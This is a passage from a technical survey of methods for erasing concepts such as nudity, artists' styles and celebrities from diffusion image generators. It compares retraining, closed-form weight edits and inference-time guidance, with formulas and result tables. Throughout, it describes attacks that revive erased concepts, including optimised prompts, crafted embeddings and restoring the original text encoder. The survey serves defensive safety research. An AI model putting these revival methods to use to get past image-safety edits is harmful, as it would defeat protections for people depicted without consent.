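Fan and colleagues thought that such methods change too many weights. Their method, SalUn (saliency unlearning), first finds the weights that matter for the target by computing how strongly a small change in each weight affects the error on pictures of the target. Weights with an effect at or above a threshold may change, and the rest stay frozen. The median worked well as the threshold, so in practice about half the weights can change.

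SalUn then trains those weights to minimise:

‖e′(x, other) − e′(x, target)‖² + β × (ordinary training error on retained concepts)

The first term links the target's prompt to some other concept, and β sets how much the retained concepts count. The choice of weights helped. When Fan and colleagues picked the weights at random, the small model produced noise for aeroplanes and worse pictures of other things. On the ten objects Gandikota and colleagues had used, SalUn removed the target from 99.8% of pictures, and on the nudity prompts it left fewer exposed body parts than ESD.

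Such percentages mean little when compared across papers. In the same experiment, Fan and colleagues report that ESD removed churches from 98.6% of pictures, but in the original ESD paper, a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of pictures after ESD. Both teams used Stable Diffusion, nearly the same prompt and the same type of classifier, so the difference probably comes from how they trained or ran ESD.

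SalUn can damage the model's general picture quality even though it freezes half the weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured picture quality after nudity removal with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. The unedited model scored 16.7, ESD 18.2 and SalUn 33.6, where lower is better. SalUn also resisted attempts to make the model produce nudity again better than any other method they tried, so its robustness may come partly from general damage to the model.

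### Subtracting what the model has learned

Task vectors turn the problem around. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first train a copy of the model to draw the target better. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is the task vector, τ, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original:

edited weights = original weights − ατ

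The number α sets the strength of the edit. Every picture in the extra training has an empty caption, so the edit is not tied to any wording. Pham, Marshall and colleagues found that ESD, by contrast, suppressed Van Gogh's style only for embeddings fairly close to that of his name. For embeddings further away, the edited model produced images in his style much as before.

They tested the idea on a small model of handwritten digits, in which each "prompt" was a list of eight numbers, so they could search the prompts almost exhaustively. They removed the digit 0 in two ways, by retraining the model to draw other digits when asked for a 0 and by subtracting a task vector. Then they tried every prompt on several grids. A grid with six possible values for each number has 6⁸ = 1,679,616 prompts. On a grid with five values, some prompts still made the retrained model draw a 0 with very high probability.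 On every grid they searched, the model edited with a task vector was much less likely to draw a 0.

Real image models have too many possible prompts for this, so to choose α, Pham, Marshall and colleagues collected 100 embeddings, at various distances from the concept's name, that made the original model draw the concept. They looked for a value of α that suppressed the concept for all 100 without too much harm elsewhere. On Stable Diffusion, a published attack prompt for Van Gogh defeated seven other erasure methods but not this one.

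Robustness required a large α, which damaged unrelated concepts. Leaving some U-Net blocks unedited reduced the damage, but the right blocks to leave varied with the target. Removing many concepts at once would probably make the damage much worse. The method also requires pictures of the target and a temporary model that is better at drawing it, so it can't be used for material that is illegal to possess.

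### Training against attacks

SalUn removed churches almost completely in its own test, but when Zhang, Chen and colleagues used an optimiser to adjust the prompts, the model generated churches again in 62% of cases. This share, called the attack success rate, was 60% for ESD.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to improve the erasure. The program searches for an input that revives the concept in the current model, trains the model against that input, then searches again because the updated model may have a different weakness. *Receler* (2023) used such a loop to train small added modules that erase the concept. Zhang, Chen and colleagues later studied the approach more systematically and called their method AdvUnlearn.

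The two halves of AdvUnlearn have opposite aims. The search looks for a small change to the prompt that makes the edited model's noise estimate match the original model's estimate for the target. The training half applies ESD to whatever the search has found. Most of their work went into keeping the model usable, as their results for nudity show:

| Method | Part of the model trained | Attack success rate | FID |
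|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | U-Net | 43% | 26.5 |
| The same, with a term for retained concepts | U-Net | 65% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn, final version | Text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

Plain adversarial training cut the attack success rate by 30 percentage points but badly reduced picture quality. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then added a penalty for changing the model's response to 243 harmless prompts, most of the form "a photo of" some object. This restored quality but removed most of the gain in robustness. Training the text encoder instead of the U-Net gave a much better compromise between the two. The penalty is essential there too. With ESD applied to the text encoder without the penalty, the model almost never produced nudity under attack, but its other pictures were ruined.

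The final version still produced nudity in 39% of attacks that worked directly on embeddings, which can take values that match no real word. Its pictures also matched their prompts slightly less well than before.

Training is also slow. Each of the 1,000 rounds includes a 30-step search and took 79 seconds on one graphics card, or about 22 hours in all, compared with five minutes for Concept Ablation. A version with a one-step search would take about three and a half hours, and its attack success rate was 29%.

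A text encoder can be moved from one model to another. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues put their retrained encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training, the attack success rate fell from 96% to 16%. In two community models that differ more from the original, it fell from 90% to 61% and from 83% to 43%. But an attacker can also swap encoders. Because the U-Net is unchanged, anyone who has the weights can load the public, original text encoder and undo the erasure completely. The method is therefore much better suited to a company's own servers than to an open-weight release.

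Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue in *STEREO* that most erasure methods give a false sense of security. STEREO, which stands for "search thoroughly enough" and "robustly erase once", splits the two halves of the loop into separate stages. The first stage uses adversarial training only to find inputs that revive the concept. In the second, the developer erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, with the help of an anchor. Because the model goes through only one round of erasure, it should be damaged less.

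Srivatsan and colleagues report that STEREO resisted attacks better than seven other methods while largely preserving the model. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a rival method, confirms that STEREO withstands the attack on embeddings but finds that picture quality suffers. Li et al. address this trade-off in *AEGIS* by comparing the update that erases the target with the one that protects everything else. When the two conflict, they remove only the conflicting part of the protective update. They report lower attack success rates, with picture quality at least as good as before.

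### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on what the model should produce instead of the target, and on reducing the compute that erasure requires. *EraseFlow* (2025) trains the model to treat the target's prompt like a safe anchor. ESD and Concept Ablation correct the noise estimate at one noise level at a time, although the model generates a picture through a whole sequence of noise levels. EraseFlow trains on whole sequences, using a technique from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to reach each possible result with a probability proportional to its reward. EraseFlow keeps the reward constant, so nobody has to build a detector to score the pictures.

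The paper reports better robustness and picture quality than earlier methods, with little computation. It also proves that the edited model's distribution matches the anchor's exactly. Such a proof describes the ideal end point of training for the prompts that the objective covers, so it doesn't show how the model will respond to prompts that were left out.

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, object to the empty prompt in ESD's training target. An empty prompt says nothing about the scene, so a model that moves from "nudity" toward it, and beyond, also loses the person's pose, the layout of the room and part of its idea of a person. Their method, PAIR, gives the model a specific alternative. They generate an unsafe picture, confirm with a classifier that it shows the target, and have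 an image editor make a safe version, for example by adding clothes. They discard pairs whose structure differs too much. The safe version then takes the place of the empty prompt:

e(x, safe) − n[e(x, unsafe) − e(x, safe)]

If the estimates are 0.8 for the unsafe version and 0.6 for the safe one, then with n = 1 the training target is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. ESD's target of −0.4 was much further from where the model started. The correction shrinks as the two pictures become more similar.

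PAIR first trains on the pictures with their captions, then on text alone so that the erasure also works for ordinary prompts. It changes the model through a variant of the LoRA adapter that treats the direction and size of each set of weights separately. Kim and colleagues had found that large changes in direction coincided with greater losses of structure, so they start the adapter from the directions that matter most for the target. They report the best overall trade-off among the methods they compared. But the developer has to produce unsafe pictures to train the model, and the model can learn only the replacements that the image editor can make.

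Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Text Prompts* that reference pictures can also teach the model to suppress anything of a similar shape. A model that has unlearned guns this way may have trouble generating cameras. Their method, TICoE, uses text and pictures together to avoid this and to cover more wordings than a single keyword does.

A language model generates a range of descriptions of the target concept. Each training step uses a random weighted average of their embeddings, so the erasure covers both the descriptions and the space between them. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, which keeps the average within the concept. An added network processes reference images at three sizes to help distinguish the target concept from things that only resemble it. The training target is the same as in ESD.

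The supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts* compares TICoE with older methods that received the same set of descriptions. Under attack, the target came back in 2% of cases with TICoE and 20% with ESD. TICoE preserved 92% of the look-alike and related concepts, while ESD preserved 60% and an earlier method that also used pictures preserved only 30%. Training took 52 minutes for TICoE and 44 for ESD. The preservation scores all look like counts out of 63, so this was probably a small test, and Li, Xiong and colleagues devised the measure themselves. ESD's 20% is also far below the 73% that Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured for nudity. The targets and settings may differ, but the gap suggests that better descriptions of the target might provide much of the protection even without a new method.

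*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also retrains the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. It aims for AdvUnlearn's robustness without having to search for attacks. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, such as a topless woman in a garden and a woman in a summer dress in a garden. A small network called a discriminator learns to tell whether encoded tokens came from the safe or the unsafe prompt, while the text encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. A second loss term keeps the encodings of safe prompts close to the originals.

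The reasoning rests on an inequality:

risk(unsafe prompts) ≤ risk(safe prompts) + ½d

Risk is the probability that a picture shows the target, and d measures how well the best available classifier can separate encoded safe prompts from encoded unsafe ones. If safe prompts produce the target 1% of the time and ½d is 0.05, unsafe prompts can produce it at most 6% of the time. The image network receives only the encoded prompt, so any difference the encoder has removed cannot affect the picture.

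Training TEA takes a few seconds. Farashah and colleagues report that on Stable Diffusion 1.4 it resists attacks, including those that use the model's weights, better than the methods they compared it with, and that quality remains good on harmless prompts. TEA also had the lowest attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a rectified-flow model for which few erasure methods exist. However, the inequality applies to prompts like those in the training pairs, and an attacker will look for prompts unlike them. As with AdvUnlearn, anyone who has the weights can also undo the erasure by restoring the original text encoder.

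## Editing the weights by direct calculation

Retraining methods adjust the weights in many small steps. For some layers, a developer can instead calculate the new weights in one step with an exact formula, known as a closed-form solution. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method of this kind, called UCE. It takes seconds and needs only a list of concepts to erase and a list to keep, without any pictures.

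### Cross-attention as a lookup

Each cross-attention layer multiplies a token's embedding c by each of two fixed matrices. One gives the token's key, which affects where in the image the token has influence, and the other gives its value, which is what the token contributes there. The key and value don't depend on the image, so for a token in a given prompt, they stay the same in a given layer at every denoising step. The layer works like a lookup table from text to visual features, and a developer can try to change one entry.

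UCE edits the key and value matrices to make each one produce the same output for the target concept as it originally did for the anchor. If W_old is one of the original matrices and c* is the anchor's embedding, the new output for the target should be v = W_old c*. The anchor can be "art" for an artist's name, and it is the empty prompt for nudity.

The entries of a real lookup table are independent, but here every embedding passes through the same matrix, so changing the output for one concept also changes it for others. UCE therefore looks for the matrix W that makes this sum as small as possible:

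Σ |Wc − v|² (over target concepts) + Σ |Wc − W_old c|² (over retained concepts)

The first sum measures how far each target is from its anchor's output, and the second how far each retained concept has moved from its original output. Both are squared distances, so the total has its minimum where its derivative with respect to W is zero. Writing E for the targets and P for the retained concepts, that condition is:

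Σ_E (Wc − v)cᵀ + Σ_P (Wc − W_old c)cᵀ = 0

Moving every term with W to the left gives:

W (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ) = Σ_E vcᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

W = (Σ_E vcᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space, which a short list can't do. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues therefore add one artificial retained term along each axis, which also keeps the whole matrix close to its original values. An earlier method, TIME, used only this general constraint. UCE's main addition is the list of specific concepts to protect.

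### A case with two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that W_old is the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The target is (1, 0), its new output should be (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) is a retained concept. Without the artificial terms, the two brackets in the solution are:

Σ vcᵀ + Σ W_old ccᵀ = rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64)

Σ ccᵀ = rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64)

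Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives a W with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). This W maps the target to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so the edit meets both conditions exactly.

A concept on neither list, (0.8, 0.6), moves to (0.45, 0.95). Its original vector equals 0.35 times the target plus 0.75 times the retained concept. Because the matrix acts linearly, the target component moves with the target.

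Adding (0.8, 0.6) to the retained list only partly helps, because there are now three conditions in two dimensions and the formula cannot satisfy all of them exactly. The target goes to about (0.07, 0.93), the newly listed concept goes to (0.59, 0.81), and the concept that had been safe moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.76, 0.64).

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and so leave much more room, but unlisted concepts still shift. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased ten artists' styles and looked at 100 other artists who were on neither the erased list nor the retained list. The effect on these artists stayed close to zero only when the retained list had at least 500 artists. Objects were easier, probably because garbage trucks, churches and French horns overlap much less than painters do. With no list of retained objects, erasing one of ten objects cut a classifier's accuracy on it from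 78% to 3% on average, while accuracy on the other nine stayed about the same (78% before, 80% after).

UCE cut the number of pictures flagged for nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for the version of ESD that trains the layers outside cross-attention, but UCE changed unrelated pictures less.

### Erasing the embeddings that bring a concept back

UCE changes the output for particular embeddings, so another embedding may still produce the old output. In the example above, the original output for the target was (1, 0), and the edited matrix produces the same output for (−0.33, 1.33). An invertible matrix can produce any output from some input.

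Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that this also happens in Stable Diffusion. After UCE, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. They then calculated the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model were closest to the original model's keys and values for "nudity". Given this embedding, the edited model drew nude figures again.

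Their method, RECE, uses this calculation to improve the erasure:

1. Erase the concept with UCE.
2. Calculate the embedding that best revives it in the edited model.
3. Erase that embedding with the same formula.
4. Repeat from step 2.

This method works like adversarial training, but it needs no training because the search for embeddings that revive the concept and the erasure of those embeddings both have exact solutions. Three rounds were enough for nudity, since the embeddings found after that no longer produced nude figures and erasing them would only have damaged the model. Even the earlier rounds badly damaged unrelated pictures until Gong, Chen and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the revived embedding. They prove that erasing an embedding of all zeros would not change the model, so erasing smaller embeddings should do less harm.

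RECE takes 3.4 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE, and changes 2.23% of the U-Net's weights. On the 4,703 test prompts that most nudity studies use, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE.

Attacks succeeded 48% of the time on average against RECE, compared with 64% against UCE. Against RECE, an attack that does not need the model's weights succeeded 13% of the time, while two that use the weights succeeded about 65% of the time. RECE searches for only one embedding per round, and an attacker who has the weights can search for many others.

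The word "nudity" is also a target biased toward female bodies. When the original model generated 60 images from that word alone, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male body part. On the test prompts, RECE cut female body parts from 204 to 8, but male ones only from 56 to 10. The revived embeddings derive from the same word, so they share its bias.

### Erasing a hundred people at once

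A company may have to erase many concepts, for example everyone who objects to fake pictures of themselves. UCE handles a list in a single calculation, but each target adds a condition that can conflict with the retained concepts. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artists, erasing some and retaining the rest. Picture quality stayed steady up to 100 erasures and collapsed at 500. The limit is lower with a shorter retained list. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that UCE badly damaged the model once it erased more than ten celebrities while retaining only 100 others.

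MACE (mass concept erasure) combines direct calculation with a little training. Editing only the target's name can fail because the text encoder mixes information between tokens, which leaves traces of the target in the prompt's other words. When Lu, Wang and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE's first step therefore applies a formula like UCE's to the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, it gives them the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had been about the sky.

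It then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each target. The original model makes eight pictures of the target, a segmentation program marks where the target appears, and 50 training steps reduce the attention between that area and the target's name. The training concentrates on the later rounds of noise removal because a portrait is only a vague outline in the early rounds, and changing that stage to erase Bill Clinton would also affect Bill Murray.

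Finally, another closed-form calculation merges the adapters into one matrix that reproduces each adapter's output for its own target. When 100 celebrities were erased and the adapters were simply averaged instead, a face recogniser identified the retained celebrities in only 32% of pictures. With the full method, it identified the retained celebrities in 85% of pictures and the erased ones in 4%, compared with 94% and 96% for the unedited model. The researchers had specifically set out to preserve the retained celebrities, so the 85% may not hold for people in neither group.

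MACE also reduced the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 111. The RECE paper reports 646 for the original model with the same prompts, detector and threshold, so small differences between papers mean little. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that performance declined as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100, and warned that this could limit the removal of thousands. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that training an adapter for every concept also takes a lot of computation.

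Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, return to pure calculation but treat the retained concepts differently. UCE trades damage to them against erasure of the targets. SPEED allows only changes that have no effect on them, and then erases the targets as well as it can. For the change Δ to the matrix, the condition is:

Δc = 0 for every retained concept c

The changes that satisfy this condition form a null space. In the two-dimensional case, with (0.6, 0.8) retained, each row of Δ must be a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). A change of this form can still erase the target, and UCE's solution also happens to satisfy the condition. But if (0.8, 0.6) must stay fixed too, Δ must be zero.

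Li, Wang and colleagues prove that UCE's damage to retained concepts cannot reach zero. The proof depends on the extra term that makes the matrix invertible, which the two-dimensional example leaves out. The exception is that retained embeddings exactly at right angles to all the targets would not move. Real embeddings are rarely so well separated, so the result still applies in practice.

SPEED has the opposite problem, because a long list of retained concepts restricts the edit too much. It therefore calculates how much a plain erasure would change each retained concept, and drops those that would change less than average. It then adds slight variations of the remaining concepts to protect similar ones as well. It also keeps fixed two inputs used for every picture, the marker that starts each prompt and the empty prompt used in guidance. When Li, Wang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style,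 these refinements reduced the change in four other artists' pictures, measured by FID, from 50 to 29.

They also compared the methods on 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities:

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 90.2% | 89.7% | None |
| Concept Ablation | 42.9% | 58.8% | 9,000 seconds |
| UCE | 0.0% | 20.9% | 2.1 seconds |
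| RECE | 2.4% | 23.7% | 11.0 seconds |
| MACE | 4.8% | 80.2% | 1,736 seconds |
| SPEED | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.0 seconds |

UCE's perfect score for erasure is misleading, because its pictures had largely stopped matching their prompts, including ordinary ones. MACE erased slightly more than SPEED but took nearly 350 times as long and preserved less. For a long list of names on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPEED looks like the better choice, although the comparison did not include attacks.

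### What breaks in newer models

All these calculations need a fixed embedding c, which the attention layers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 do not provide. As *RefDiT* (2026) describes, each layer computes queries, keys and values for both the text and the picture and combines them in a single attention operation. Information therefore also flows from the picture to the text. After the first such layer, the vector for a word depends on the unfinished picture and the noise level, so there is no single vector that a developer could look up and replace.

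The text encoders have changed as well. FLUX uses T5, a language model, alongside CLIP. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *EraseAnything++* that T5 represents whole sentences more than single words. This makes it harder to choose which concepts to retain by measuring how similar their embeddings are to the target's.

Retraining methods are easier to move to other models because they need only the network's output, but many still need new code. For its comparison on FLUX, *GEM* (2026) found only two existing methods built for that model, EraseFlow and EraseAnything. It adapted ESD and Concept Ablation by training the query and key matrices in the blocks where text and image still have separate weights. It left out Receler and STEREO because the methods or their published code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

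One way to keep using direct calculation is to apply it before the model combines the text with the image. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) edits FLUX's embedding layers, where the input is still fixed, and reports that both UCE and its own formula effectively erased objects such as cassette players. Li, Wang and colleagues adapted SPEED to Stable Diffusion 3, but they support it with only a few example images.

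Another approach is to edit only the CLIP encoder and put it into FLUX without further training. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) did this and nearly halved the amount of nudity, while ordinary pictures matched their prompts as well as before. The rest may remain because the unedited T5 encoder still passes on the full prompt.

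### Methods built for FLUX

EraseAnything adapts ESD to rectified-flow models and alternates between erasing the target concept and restoring unrelated ones. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), it trains a LoRA adapter on only the matrices that produce the text's queries and keys, in the blocks with separate weights for text and images. During erasure, it shuffles the prompt's words so that the adapter learns to suppress the concept rather than a position in the prompt.

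One term protects everything else by keeping pictures from a fixed set of prompts close to the originals. Another pushes the target's attention features away from those of a synonym and toward those of unrelated concepts chosen by a language model, so that the erasure covers more than the exact word.

The two tasks can pull the weights in opposite directions. Fan, Jiang and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original method, address this in EraseAnything++ with a limit on the damage that each training step may do. If g is the direction that best improves erasure and h the direction that best improves preservation, the update is:

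g + λh, with λ = (−g·h − ε)/|h|²

Here ε is the damage allowed per step, and λ is set to zero whenever the formula gives a negative number. Suppose g = (1, 0), h = (−0.6, 0.8) and ε = 0.1. The product g·h is −0.6, so the plain erasing update would do six times the permitted damage. The formula gives λ = 0.5 and an update of (0.7, 0.4), whose product with h is −0.1, the permitted limit.

The sum of the allowances then roughly limits the total damage, but only as measured on the concepts in the preservation objective. Fan, Jiang and colleagues report that, on FLUX and the video model Open-Sora, EraseAnything++ erases more and preserves quality better than earlier methods.

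Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, avoid the attention layers altogether. They also judge only the finished picture, where ESD and Concept Ablation correct the network at every noise level. They argue that changing every step alters the model more than necessary. Their objective is:

‖F′(x, target) − F(x, empty)‖² + β‖F′(x, retained) − F(x, retained)‖²

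F is the original model's process from starting noise x to finished picture, F′ is the edited model's, and β sets the weight of preservation. Given a prompt for the target, the edited model should produce the picture that the original would have made from the same noise with no prompt. Training backpropagates through every step of generation. To save memory, the program stores only the result of each step and recalculates the rest when needed. The researchers used FLUX.1 schnell, a version that needs few steps.

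The edit itself switches neurons off. Training learns a mask of ones and zeros, and every neuron with a zero stops contributing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues expected this to be more robust than adjusting weights, because it removes connections that the concept depends on. A vision-language model then judged how often the target still appeared:

| Method | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, prompts from real users | Guns, knives and drugs | Fictional characters |
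|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 64% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 22% | 23% | 78% | 81% |
| Concept Ablation | 42% | 22% | 90% | 11% |
| Minimalist erasure | 4% | 9% | 43% | 10% |

The method did best in every column of the table, and removing nudity reduced general picture quality only slightly (an FID of 41.3, against 40.4 for the unedited model). But weapons and drugs still appeared in 43% of pictures, too many for a safety team to rely on the method to remove them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute these failures to the small size of the objects in the picture.

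On three sets of prompts from one attack, nudity appeared 12% to 19% of the time, down from about 80%. These prompts appear to be ready-made rather than found by a new search against the edited model, so the result is better evidence of protection against someone who can only enter prompts than against someone who has the weights. The method needed only 20 training prompts, but it depended on a filter that kept those with consistent backgrounds. Without the filter, nudity on ordinary prompts rose from 4% to 28%.

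Zhang, Jin and colleagues also compared the effects of masking different parts of FLUX. Masking neurons in the attention layers alone left nudity in 34% of pictures. Masking the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, together with the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers between steps, left it in 4%. Much of what FLUX needs to draw nudity therefore seems to lie outside the attention layers, where an edit to the link between words and pictures would not reach it.

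## Suppressing a concept while the image is being made

A developer can also leave the weights alone and intervene each time the model makes an image, by changing the guidance, the encoded prompt, or the numbers that pass between the network's layers. This kind of intervention is easy to adjust, but anyone who runs the model can easily leave it out.

### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

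The simplest tool of this kind is the negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. Ordinary guidance starts from the network's estimate without a prompt and moves toward its estimate with one. With a negative prompt n, the program starts from the estimate for n instead:

e(x,n) + s[e(x,c) − e(x,n)]

Suppose that for one number in the latent, the network estimates 0.2 without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.8 with the negative prompt. At a guidance scale of s = 3, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. Using the negative prompt's estimate in place of the no-prompt estimate gives 0.8 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1. This takes no extra computation, because the network still makes two estimates per step.

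Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, object that negative prompts change the whole picture too much, and that users would lose a tool they need for other purposes. Their own method, SLD, keeps the ordinary starting point and subtracts a safety term, γ:

e(x) + s[e(x,c) − e(x) − γ], where γ = μ[e(x,u) − e(x)]

Here u is a text that lists 20 kinds of unwanted content, such as violence, nudity and drug use. The factor μ decides where the term applies, and the program calculates it separately for every number in the latent:

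μ = min(1, k|e(x,c) − e(x,u)|) if e(x,c) − e(x,u) < λ, and otherwise μ = 0

(The published equation has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes a cap at 1.) The term switches on only where the estimate for the user's prompt is below the estimate for the unsafe text, or above it by less than the threshold λ. The recommended values of k are so large that μ is nearly always 0 or 1. In the example above, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so μ = 1, γ = 0.6 and the result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.7. If the unsafe estimate were 0.1, the difference would be 0.4, so the term would stay off and the result would be the usual 1.1, whereas a negative prompt would change it to 1.3.

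SLD also waits for a number of warm-up steps, so that the layout of the picture can form first. A momentum term strengthens the correction where it keeps pointing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings and tested them on I2P, the 4,703 prompts that most nudity studies use, this time counting all kinds of inappropriate content:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | k | λ | Pictures flagged |
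|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% |

The paper describes negative prompts as less effective than SLD, but in these results they did better than SLD's weak setting and about as well as its medium one. The 9% at the maximum setting is roughly the classifier's false alarm rate, so many of those pictures may have been harmless. In nude images, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger ones something more like a dress.

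SLD needs a third noise estimate at every step. In a timing test in *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024), SLD took 9.8 seconds per picture, compared with 6.8 for a model edited with UCE. Both SLD and negative prompts require the program to compute guidance from separate noise estimates. The open version of FLUX.1 Kontext predicts the guided result directly, so a developer would have to add that calculation back to use either method.

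### Taking the unsafe part out of a prompt

SAFREE, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, works mainly on the encoded prompt. It needs no training, only a list of unsafe terms:

1. The program encodes the terms. All the combinations of their embeddings form the unsafe subspace.
2. It leaves out each token of the user's prompt in turn, averages the embeddings of the rest, and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace.
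3. It flags a token if leaving it out gives a distance more than 1% above the average for the other tokens.
4. It removes the part of each flagged token's embedding that lies in the unsafe subspace.

In "a bleeding soldier in a field", for example, the prompt should move away from a subspace for violence when "bleeding" is missing.

The last step is a projection. If the columns of a matrix C are the embeddings of the unsafe terms, a token's embedding p becomes:

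p − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀp

In a two-dimensional example, the only unsafe direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a flagged token is (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the unsafe part of the token is 1 × (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting it from the token leaves (0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to the unsafe direction.

SAFREE then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings, because the network may draw badly from an input unlike any real prompt. This second projection can bring back a little of the unsafe part. SAFREE uses the altered prompt for only some of the steps, between 5 and 9 with the published settings, and for more of them when the projection changed the prompt a lot. Finally, it weakens some coarse features of the unfinished picture.

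Yoon and colleagues compared SAFREE with other methods for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here measures the distance from the original model's pictures of ordinary scenes:

| Method | Changes the weights | Nudity, I2P prompts | Nudity, four sets of attack prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 18% | 70–99% | – |
| SLD, maximum | No | 12% | 48–84% | 50.5 |
| SAFREE | No | 3% | 11–59% | 36.4 |
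| UCE | Yes | 10% | 33–87% | 31.3 |
| RECE | Yes | 6% | 13–68% | 37.6 |
| MACE | Yes | 2% | 8–18% | 52.2 |

SAFREE did much better than SLD and about as well as RECE. MACE resisted attacks far better but changed ordinary pictures more. SAFREE's main advantage over these weight edits is that it transfers easily between models. Without retraining, it roughly halved unsafe output on SDXL and on Stable Diffusion 3, whose attention layers have no fixed embedding for UCE's formula to edit. But SAFREE uses a list of terms to define the unsafe subspace, so it can miss what the list doesn't cover.

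### Redirecting prompts with a trained module

*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the word list with a small trained network. At each step, the network uses the prompt's embedding, the unfinished picture and the step number to assess whether the picture is becoming unsafe. If so, it changes the embedding and keeps the change for the next few steps.

The detector needs all three inputs. On a set of attack prompts, a version given only the text detected the danger at 52% of steps, while the full version did so at 75%. A version given only the picture performed close to chance in the early steps, when the latent is still mostly noise. A single detection triggers the module, and the full version caught 99.6% of the attack prompts at some step. This rule also gives a harmless prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

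For each token, the module predicts a direction d, a strength α between 0 and 1, and a mask that limits the change to the tokens responsible. With the mask already applied to d, the new embedding is:

p + α‖p‖d

Multiplying by ‖p‖ keeps the change proportional to the length of the token's embedding. The module learns from pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, and is trained to predict the direction given by the difference between their embeddings.

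On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeRedir removed nudity from 99.8% of pictures, and Van Gogh's style and churches from 97% each. For prompts about people, it kept a person in the picture 96% of the time, nearly as often as the original model (97%). The module takes up 50 megabytes and adds less than 1.5% to the time per picture. When Liu and colleagues attached it to six related models without retraining, it removed at least 94% of each target.

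An optimised attack on SafeRedir brought nudity back in 9% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 50%. Liu and colleagues then modified the attack so that it also tried to evade the detector, and it succeeded in at most 8% of cases. An attack designed for a particular defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so the low success rate may be due more to a weakness in the modified attack than to the strength of SafeRedir.

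Liu and colleagues did not test SLD or SAFREE, and comparing results across papers would be unreliable. For example, on prompts from the same attack, they found that ESD let nudity through 6% of the time, while Yoon and colleagues found 87%.

### Splitting activations into features

Sparse autoencoders act deeper inside the model, on its activations, which are the numbers each layer passes on as the model makes an image. A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so switching it off would damage all of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the training works, many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

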